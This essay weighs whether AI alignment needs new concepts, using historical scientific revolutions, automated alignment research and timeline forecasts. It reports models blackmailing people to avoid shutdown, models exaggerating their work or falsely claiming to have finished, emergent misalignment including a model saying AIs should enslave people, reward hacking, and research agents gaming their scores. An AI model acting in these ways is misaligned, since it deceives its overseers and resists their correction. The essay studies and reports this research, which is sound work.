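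Alignment might not need new concepts, even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that there will be no second chances. Researchers would have to predict how an AI will behave in a situation they can't test, but existing concepts might be good enough for that. Carlsmith points out that engineers also needed a deep understanding of rockets and nuclear reactors, and got it from work they could check by experiment or mathematics.

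### Do hard problems need a compelling insight?

Richard Ngo's *Intuitions about solving hard problems* (2022) gives a more direct reason to expect new concepts. Ngo, an alignment researcher, thinks that someone who has made an important breakthrough should be able to explain its central idea so that even listeners who don't believe it can easily see it would be a big step if true. Einstein's claim that time is relative passes this test, as do the main ideas of Darwin, Newton and Shannon.

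Ngo applied the test to eight ideas from alignment research and related areas. One is that an AI will let people correct it if it is unsure what they want. Ngo doesn't believe this. Another is that people can supervise a hard task by splitting it into easier parts. He thinks people already do this whenever they judge something complicated, so the real insight would have to be about how to split the task, and researchers have made little progress on that. He concludes that none of the eight ideas is enough to solve the hardest version of the alignment problem.

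Ngo also explains why he doesn't expect trial and error to make up for the missing insight. In most machine learning, researchers who try many variations often find one that measurably works better. But he thinks the training that makes an AI more generally intelligent also tends to make it misaligned, so researchers who keep adjusting their proposals without a guiding idea are more likely to end up with one whose flaw they can no longer see.

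Ngo lists some counterexamples himself. Turing's machines could have looked like a complicated mess to anyone who hadn't seen what he proved with them, and physicists at first saw Planck's units of energy as a trick to make the equations work. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, objected that Ngo judges Darwin and Einstein by their finished theories but Turing by his unfinished one, and that ideas look more compelling once a field has adopted them. Ngo answered that Darwin's insight also needed decades of work.

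Modern AI is the most awkward case for Ngo's argument. Neural networks became the field's main approach after 2012 mainly because of more data and computing power, not a new insight of the kind he describes. Ngo accepts that alignment might also be mostly engineering, if careful use of existing methods produces aligned AIs that can solve the rest of the problem.

### Engineering before theory

Steam engines are the usual example of engineering that worked before anyone understood it. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built the first practical engine. It condensed steam in a cylinder to leave a partial vacuum, and air pressure pushed the piston down. In the 1760s James Watt realised that the engine wasted heat by warming and cooling the same cylinder on every stroke, so he condensed the steam in a separate chamber.

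Nobody had a theory of heat engines until 1824, when Sadi Carnot worked one out by thinking about the engines that already existed. In modern terms, he found that an engine can turn at most

1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that uses steam at 100°C and cools it to 20°C can never be more than about 21 percent efficient. Engineers had improved steam engines for more than a century without knowing that there was a limit.

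Early engineers could also learn from their failures. When boilers exploded and killed people, there were always other engineers to build safer ones. Yudkowsky and Soares say we can't count on that with superhuman AI.

Medicine shows another danger of working without a theory. Naval doctors knew in the eighteenth century that lemon juice prevents scurvy, but not why. In the 1860s the British navy switched to limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and sailors on later polar expeditions got scurvy again. Alignment methods that work on today's models could similarly fail on very different ones, and researchers who don't know why the methods work might not predict the failure.

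The best argument for continuing with current methods is that they have been improving how AI models behave. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes how his colleagues at Anthropic measure this. One AI puts the tested model in a tempting situation, such as facing shutdown unless it harms someone, and another AI judges how it behaves. Anthropic's models misbehaved much less in these tests in November 2025 than in May. Several models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some training data aimed at this kind of behaviour, and from September the behaviour almost disappeared.

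In early 2025, Leike was nervous enough about where training was heading to write an internal memo, which he says aged badly. He admits the tests are very imperfect. A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. But when Anthropic removed training data that had made one model more likely to recognise tests, the model's behaviour also improved.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that exaggerate what they have done, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures published by the developers. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples.

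The two accounts are compatible, since Leike's examples are mostly of dramatic misbehaviour and Redwood's are of careless or dishonest work. But alignment research is difficult and its results are hard to check, so the problems Redwood describes matter more if AI is going to do the research.

Leike doesn't think current methods will be enough for superhuman AI. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. His team spent much of 2025 trying to improve supervision of hard tasks without clear right answers, and made little progress. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which its author adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, takes a similar position. It calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but, as its title says, considers the problem unsolved. Even people who think the problem is solvable expect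 some danger to remain. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7 percent, given international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

The disagreement is therefore narrower than it seems. Leike wants to use current methods to align an AI that is about as good as people at alignment research, then have it work out how to align more capable systems. If he is right, people may not need to find the missing concepts themselves, but the concepts will probably still have to be found.

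### Mistakes as raw material

Shimi holds a position between Ngo's and Leike's. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), he says he wouldn't bet on any existing alignment proposal but thinks the field is making progress. He argues that scientists rarely reach a new theory in one step and usually build it from partly wrong ideas, as Einstein built on failed attempts to reconcile mechanics with electromagnetism. Shimi takes the idea of a good mistake from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied his friend Yutaka Taniyama for making many mistakes "mostly in the right direction".

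This fits the history of quantum mechanics, whose founders learned from 25 years of failed theories. It also fits Carnot, who needed engines to study. Ngo partly agrees, since he expects the necessary insights to be much easier to find once researchers can study more advanced AI. So a field that needs new concepts may still have good reason to do a lot of ordinary engineering first.

One reader of Shimi's essay objected to the comparison because many poor-looking ideas in the history of science turned out to be useful for something, while alignment researchers need ideas that solve one particular problem. Another warned that some problems have no solution, and that somebody should check whether alignment is one of them. Hilbert, for example, hoped to put mathematics on a basis that was complete and free of contradictions, but Gödel proved that this was impossible. Shimi agreed that the question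 was worth exploring.

### Where is alignment on the three-stage clock?

The length of a conceptual revolution is measured from when researchers in the field recognise the problem, which is hard to date for alignment. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. Hardly anyone worked on the problem until Yudkowsky began writing about it at length around 2001. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought it to a wide audience in 2014, and researchers at Google and OpenAI published a list of concrete safety problems in 2016. Any date from 2001 to 2016 is defensible, which puts the start between 10 and 25 years ago.

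If alignment still lacks its central idea, it is in the first stage. Only three of the 21 historical revolutions spent 18 years or more in that stage: sun-centred astronomy, information theory and special relativity. Alignment would be one of the slower cases if we count from 2001, but an ordinary one if we count from 2016. For most of the time since 2001, very few people worked on alignment, and they had no capable AI to experiment on.

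The central idea may also exist already. In 2018, for example, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, so that each exposes the other's errors. If debate or something like it is the solution, alignment has been in the second stage for about eight years. Nobody can tell yet whether it is, just as nobody in 1870 could have known that the central idea of genetics had already been published.

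In Kuhn's account, scientific revolutions start with anomalies. Alignment began as a worry about machines that didn't exist yet, but researchers now have real systems that surprise them. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave people. About a fifth of its answers to one selected set of questions were misaligned. The effect disappeared when the examples showed a user asking for insecure code for a computer security class.

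The team called this emergent misalignment. Researchers they surveyed before publication found the results very surprising, so the finding may be an anomaly.

A team at OpenAI offered an explanation that June. Language models learn to imitate many kinds of people from their training text, and some patterns of activity inside a model correspond to kinds of character. Training on bad examples strengthened a pattern that was otherwise most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening this pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

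This doesn't explain why the model became bad in general, when being bad at one thing would also have matched its training. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues showed that a model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject, but they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour on others. Without the penalty, training favoured the general change, which fitted the examples better and required a smaller adjustment to the model.

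An Anthropic study from November 2025 also supports the explanation based on character. A model that learned to cheat on coding tests during training became misaligned in other ways. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this other misalignment, presumably because cheating no longer implied anything bad about the character it was playing.

Emergent misalignment is probably not an anomaly that requires new concepts. Researchers found a good partial explanation within four months, using concepts and tools they already had. It is more like the puzzle of Uranus's orbit than that of Mercury's. But emergent misalignment shows how little researchers knew about what models learn from training. If they come to think of training mainly as choosing a character, and only secondarily as rewarding behaviour, that could start a conceptual change.

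### Could AI do the conceptual part?

Carlsmith divides alignment research into three kinds according to how people can check it. The first aims to improve a number, such as a test score. The second is ordinary experimental science, where researchers judge whether a hypothesis fits the data and what else it predicts. One of his examples is research on emergent misalignment. He calls the third kind conceptual research, and people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it, as they do in philosophy. It includes defining what an agent is and judging whether a whole strategy for making AI safe is sound.

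By Carlsmith's definition, Einstein's work on relativity wasn't conceptual research, even though it changed the basic concepts of physics, because physicists could check it with mathematics and experiments. An AI could therefore cause a conceptual revolution while doing what Carlsmith considers ordinary science. The difficult case is a new concept that nobody can test before they have to rely on it.

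Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about using AI for experimental work. Alignment researchers can look inside a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer, which biologists can't do with a brain. He expects superhuman AI to require a lot of conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI that matches top human researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

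AIs that are good at experiments could then help people learn to check conceptual work. For example, researchers could test whether physicists from other specialities, who couldn't judge string theory work unaided, can use a model to reach recent string theory results that the model hasn't seen. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

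The alignment researchers Steven Byrnes and John Wentworth took part in a discussion of whether Carlsmith's division is right. One objection was that ordinary experiments also rest on unnoticed assumptions. For example, estimates of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals are about 1 millisecond in some sources and about 10 in others. The lower figure apparently measures how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between two cells, which it may do by drifting away rather than being reabsorbed. A scientist who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers and attribute the difference to the complexity of biology.

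Carlsmith answered that somebody has to identify the mistaken assumption, but other people can then test it. The critic replied that this works only when an AI points out a flaw. If the AI says that a paper is missing nothing important, people can't easily check that it is right. This seems the stronger point, because a missing concept is the kind of omission that nobody would notice. Both agreed that companies will want AI that is good at this sort of thinking, since the rest of science needs it too.

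Another participant thought it would be simpler to distinguish work that is easy to check from work that is hard to check. In geology, the people who first saw that the continents move could keep collecting evidence until everyone else was persuaded. Philosophers have no such way to end an argument, so bad ideas can survive indefinitely.

Wentworth worries most about "slop", meaning output that looks fine to a reader in a hurry but isn't. In his scenario, an AI company asks its AI how to align a much more capable successor and gets a plausible answer with a mistake in it. The company follows the advice, and by the time anyone notices the mistake, the successor is too powerful to correct. This can happen even if the AI intends no harm. Wentworth concludes that people must understand a lot about alignment themselves before they can safely hand the problem over to AI.

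Bowkis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering how a company would decide that a new AI is safe. It would have to combine many pieces of evidence, and they may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a dangerous AI has a 20 percent chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, it passes all five with a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that all the tests share a false assumption that lets a dangerous AI through. The probability becomes

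0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.05,

or about 1 in 20. More tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

They expect such errors to be harder to catch when AIs do the research. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and training a model to win people's approval mainly removes the mistakes people notice. Models also make mistakes people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an AI might save a test for hidden disloyalty under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

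### What automated researchers have achieved

AI was doing useful alignment research by 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces faults such as flattery and political bias in other models with very little human help.

In April, Anthropic announced a more ambitious experiment on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. This stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

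(trained student's score − teacher's score) / (best student's score − teacher's score),

where the best student is the strong model trained on correct answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report that two of them spent a week adjusting published methods and recovered 23 percent. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 percent.

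When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a larger system, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, though they suspect they applied it badly. The agents did much better when each started in a different direction. Otherwise, they soon converged on a few approaches, which supports the concern that attempts by copies of one model are not really independent.

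*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on ten faults in small models, including deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and the improvements mostly held up on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while methods proposed by experienced researchers closed 20 percent on average.

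The comparison with people isn't quite fair. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The agents' methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions. The improved models did worse on this in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

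Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to what Leike has in mind. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This impressive result is good evidence that AI can take over much of the routine work of making models behave well.

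All these experiments belong to Carlsmith's first kind of research, which aims to improve a number. The agents also relied heavily on existing ideas. On flattery, 98 percent of their proposals used one published technique, in which a model learns from its own honest answers. They could be more original when the researchers rejected familiar proposals. An AI judge then rated the winning methods as more novel than the human ones, but the original method did better than the usual one on one fault and worse on another. Even the more original proposals were new training methods, and the agents had no reason to question what the tests measured.

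Chen and colleagues note that the approach doesn't work for faults that are too new or too rare to have a test, because the agents then have nothing to improve. Somebody had to decide that flattery was a fault and how to recognise it before the agents could start.

The agents may still help with that step by showing where a measure is wrong. In the April experiment, they worked out some of the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, and they ran code that they were supposed to judge with only the weak model's help. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Leike suggests writing down a standard for good research, letting AI try to meet it, and revising the standard until it is hard to cheat. Thousands of agents could find loopholes in a proposed definition of alignment far faster than cryptographers found the gaps in their own definitions, as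 long as somebody recognises each loophole.

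## How does the base rate compare with the time left?

A 40-year median for past conceptual revolutions is much less worrying if twenty years remain than if two do, and less worrying still if AI can do much of the work. Thousands of AI agents could speed up the search for a theory of alignment, but better agents also mean people need the theory sooner.

### What each forecast dates

Published forecasts of AI progress differ by more than twenty years, partly because they are about different events.

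The best-known trend is the growth in models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the testing organisation METR that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached about 27 hours. If the trend continues, horizons will reach a working month by about September 2027 and a working year by about October 2028.

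We can't use this trend to predict when an AI could do conceptual research, because nobody knows what time horizon that would require. The horizons themselves are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks, but that a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size equals only about four months of progress at the current rate.

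The gap between tests and ordinary work may matter more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths estimated from METR's trend with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own research work. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so AI performance on real work would be about 18 months behind the trend. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

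The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does forecast dates. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, discussed the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI was multiplying coding speed by 2, that the amount by which this multiplier exceeded 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would raise the multiplier to about 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

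By November the group expected a more demanding event even sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. At that point a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

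They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues estimated that contribution as a 1.7-times speed-up. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of so much acceleration by November.

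They then extrapolated in several ways. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027, estimates by people using the AI gave mid-2028, and the group's own model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. These results agree fairly well, but most depend on information from one company. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. The forecast could easily move back, since it moved this far in three months.

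*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80 percent gives an overall chance of about 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

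The panel's dates are probably too late. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before any of that year's AI solutions to famous mathematical problems. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80 percent reliability to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, but METR reported one of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

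| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI | about May 2028, on Kokotajlo's estimates |
| Lifland and colleagues | Company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
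| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give no date. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

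This lag in adoption gives alignment researchers more time if the danger comes from AI running hospitals, banks and power grids. But if the danger comes from an AI company using its own models to build much more capable ones, slow adoption elsewhere makes little difference.

### How to adjust a historical duration for AI

Suppose a conceptual revolution has several stages and would take Tᵢ years in stage i without AI. AI can speed up a share fᵢ of that time by a factor of sᵢ, and the rest takes as long as before. The new total is

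T' = Σ Tᵢ[(1 − fᵢ) + fᵢ/sᵢ].

Computer scientists use the same reasoning, which they call Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it.

Suppose a revolution takes 40 years: 15 to find the idea, 10 to turn it into a usable theory and 15 to reach a working consensus. Suppose also that AI can make 80 percent of the first stage, 90 percent of the second and 30 percent of the third go ten times faster. These numbers are invented, but the share for consensus is low because habits and incentives often caused the delay in past revolutions.

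- Finding the idea takes 15 × (0.2 + 0.08) = 4.2 years.
- Making it usable takes 10 × (0.1 + 0.09) = 1.9 years.
- Reaching consensus takes 15 × (0.7 + 0.03) = 10.95 years.

The total falls from 40 years to about 17. If people can act on the theory without waiting for a consensus, it falls to about 6.

| Assumptions | Years to consensus | Years to a usable theory |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 40 | 25 |
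| Twofold speed-up | 27 | 14.5 |
| Tenfold speed-up | 17 | 6 |
| Tenfold, but AI speeds up only 30% of the search for the idea | 24 | 13 |
| AI does its share instantly | 14.5 | 4 |

Raising the speed-up beyond tenfold helps little. An infinitely fast AI would save only about two more years on the way to a usable theory, because it can't speed up four years of that work. Reducing AI's share of the first stage from 80 to 30 percent adds nearly seven years.

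A tenfold speed-up is far more than anyone has measured for research as a whole. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Those randomly assigned the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The speed-up over people working without AI would presumably be larger. But making a program run faster is the sort of easily measured task that suits AI.

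The speed-up may not stay at two for long, however. In the example, the parts of alignment research that AI can speed up amount to 21 years of work before there is a usable theory. If Kokotajlo's estimates for coding also applied to those parts, a speed-up that started at two and grew at his rate would complete them in about two years, as would a constant speed-up of ten. The tenfold assumption is therefore reasonable if AI speeds up this research as it does coding, but even for coding the evidence varies widely. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a study that found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably an underestimate, and a survey of Anthropic staff whose answers averaged 4.

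The evidence that AI can do 80 percent of the search for a new idea is weaker still. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warns that the acceleration may not extend to other work. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. In their test, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

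METR has also tested models on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results matter for alignment, which needs good tests and involves arguments that people can't settle by experiment. For now, the row with a 30 percent share seems closer to the truth than the one with 80 percent, although a few months of progress could change that.

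### Five years or twenty?

The stages of 15, 10 and 15 years are a made-up example. We can also apply the same shares to each of the 21 historical cases and count how many would have finished before a deadline. Five years is a fairly generous deadline for people with short timelines, and twenty years is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's medians.

| Speed-up | Usable theory within 5 years | Usable theory within 20 years | Consensus within 5 years | Consensus within 20 years |
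|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 21 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Twofold | 8 | 14 | 0 | 9 |
| Tenfold | 10 | 21 | 2 | 14 |

With a tenfold speed-up and twenty years, every case would have produced a usable theory in time, though natural selection and sun-centred astronomy only by months. With five years, the chance of a usable theory in time looks no better than even. If the deadline is two years away, as it might be if Lifland and colleagues are right, only seven cases would have met it even with the tenfold speed-up.

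These counts are too optimistic. They include Mendel's theory and the critique of significance testing, which both had little effect for decades. All the cases except the critique eventually succeeded, and the counts use the optimistic shares from the example. The continental drift result is particularly doubtful, because AI couldn't have surveyed the ocean floor 90 percent faster by thinking.

Alignment researchers have already spent 10 to 25 years looking for a central idea, but nobody can tell how much longer the search will take.

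### Does the whole field have to agree?

Waiting for consensus takes eleven of the seventeen years in the example, so it matters whether a single AI developer could act sooner. Semmelweis's clinic introduced hand-washing without waiting for other doctors to accept his theory, and most of them never did.

He could count the deaths in his clinic, and they fell within a year. A developer with a new theory of alignment may get no such feedback in time, and a wrong theory might look as good to its inventors as a correct one.

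So somebody outside the group that invented the method probably has to check it, though a few dozen specialists might be enough, rather than a whole field. In the quickest historical cases, the step from usable theory to consensus took three to five years. At the example's rate, that step would take two to four years, and the total would be eight to ten years instead of six or seventeen.

Checkers also need to see the evidence. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data, but said its redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers. A company that thought it had solved alignment might withhold its evidence for the same reason, since a method for controlling AI could also help rivals build better products. Outside checkers who saw the evidence might be convinced, but everyone else would have to trust them.

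If several companies could build dangerous AI, all of them would have to use the alignment method, so agreement among a few specialists would not be enough. Companies would be more willing to use the method if it were cheap and made their products more reliable. A government could require it, but officials would need to know which method to require. Requiring a method takes less than a working consensus, because companies follow many safety rules whose scientific basis their staff have never examined.

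### New AI paradigms can also arrive quickly

Some people use the history of slow conceptual change to argue for longer timelines. They think today's language models can't become as capable as people without a new paradigm, which they expect to take decades. Scott Alexander responded to this argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026).

He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If t years have passed since the last new paradigm, the chance that another arrives within x years is

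x/(t + x).

If the last advance was t years ago, the median wait for the next is therefore t years, and there is a 25 percent chance of waiting no more than t/3. Alexander dates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to 2017. Nine years have passed, so there is a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25 percent chance of an advance of that size within about five years.

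Alexander considers two objections. The first is that later paradigms might be harder to find than earlier ones, but he thinks the growing number of researchers makes up for this, and that AI will add to their number. The second is that a new paradigm might take years to become useful, as the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. He says companies spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. He also expects that if progress with language models stopped, companies would spend a few months trying existing alternatives and then continue.

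The argument works well against anyone who is confident that a new paradigm is far off, but it depends heavily on which advances count. Neural networks took about 72 years to reach a working consensus, but Alexander gets much shorter waits by counting from recent milestones. Lindy's law also uses only the time that has passed, so it can give no more than a rough estimate.

The same rule gives moderately encouraging odds for alignment. If people have been looking for the central idea for 10 to 25 years, they have a 17 to 33 percent chance of finding it in the next five years and a 44 to 67 percent chance in the next twenty. Those odds cover only the first stage. Alignment ideas are also harder to check than AI paradigms, because a company can tell within months whether a new kind of model does better on its tests, and no similar test exists for an alignment idea. A new AI paradigm could also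 arrive first and make some existing alignment methods obsolete.

### What to do with the time

Lifland and colleagues conclude from short timelines that AI development should slow down, through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher and would use it to build still more capable AI. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but warn against slowing down for its own sake. Their example of what can go wrong is the resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

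Extra years would help most if AI were already speeding up alignment research a great deal. Moving the deadline from five years to seven raises the number of historical cases with a usable theory from 10 to 14 if the speed-up is tenfold, but only from 8 to 9 if it is twofold. This makes it hard to choose when to pause. If companies stopped now and the speed-up stayed twofold, reaching a usable theory in the example would take a pause of more than 14 years. If they waited until the speed-up was tenfold, a six-year pause would be enough, but they would first have to build more capable AI and be sure they could still stop.

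Soares proposes starting the long serial work as early as possible. In the example, four years of the work can't be sped up, so with a five-year deadline researchers would have to begin it within a year. If his strands take 25 years each, they are too long even for a twenty-year deadline unless AI can shorten them. Early conceptual work is cheap compared with building AI, since it needs few people and little computing power. But it is hard to know which work to fund when nobody can say which parts are serial.

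Leike plans to automate alignment research, and everything in the tenfold rows depends on that happening. The plan could fail if there is too little time between AI that can do most of the research and AI that needs the finished theory. On the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, that interval might be less than a year, which would be too short for four years of serial work. In August, Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, allowed for unknown serial bottlenecks by setting a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that beats top experts, but he applied it in only a quarter of his simulations.

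In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead also raised the more hopeful possibility that poor judgement and misalignment will hold back the automation of coding. A company can't hand its research over to models that exaggerate their results. If these flaws do hold back automation, companies have a commercial reason to make progress on alignment, and slow progress there would also delay dangerous AI. But an AI could be honest enough to be a useful programmer and still be unsafe to trust with much more power.

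The remaining option is a more modest goal than aligning AI of any capability, such as building the trustworthy, human-level AI researcher that Carlsmith hopes for. If he is right that this needs no major untestable concepts, the 40-year median doesn't apply, and engineers can use methods that already work fairly well. People would still need to work out how to align more capable AI, but they would have trustworthy AI researchers to help.

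Kapoor and colleagues would demand even less of alignment. They see it as only one of several defences and think the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm when AI goes wrong or people misuse it. They expect highly capable models to be widely available, so some people who don't care about alignment will have them, whatever researchers discover. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, would help in that case and don't require a new concept. They would help much less against the kind of AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which could find ways around defences that people had built.
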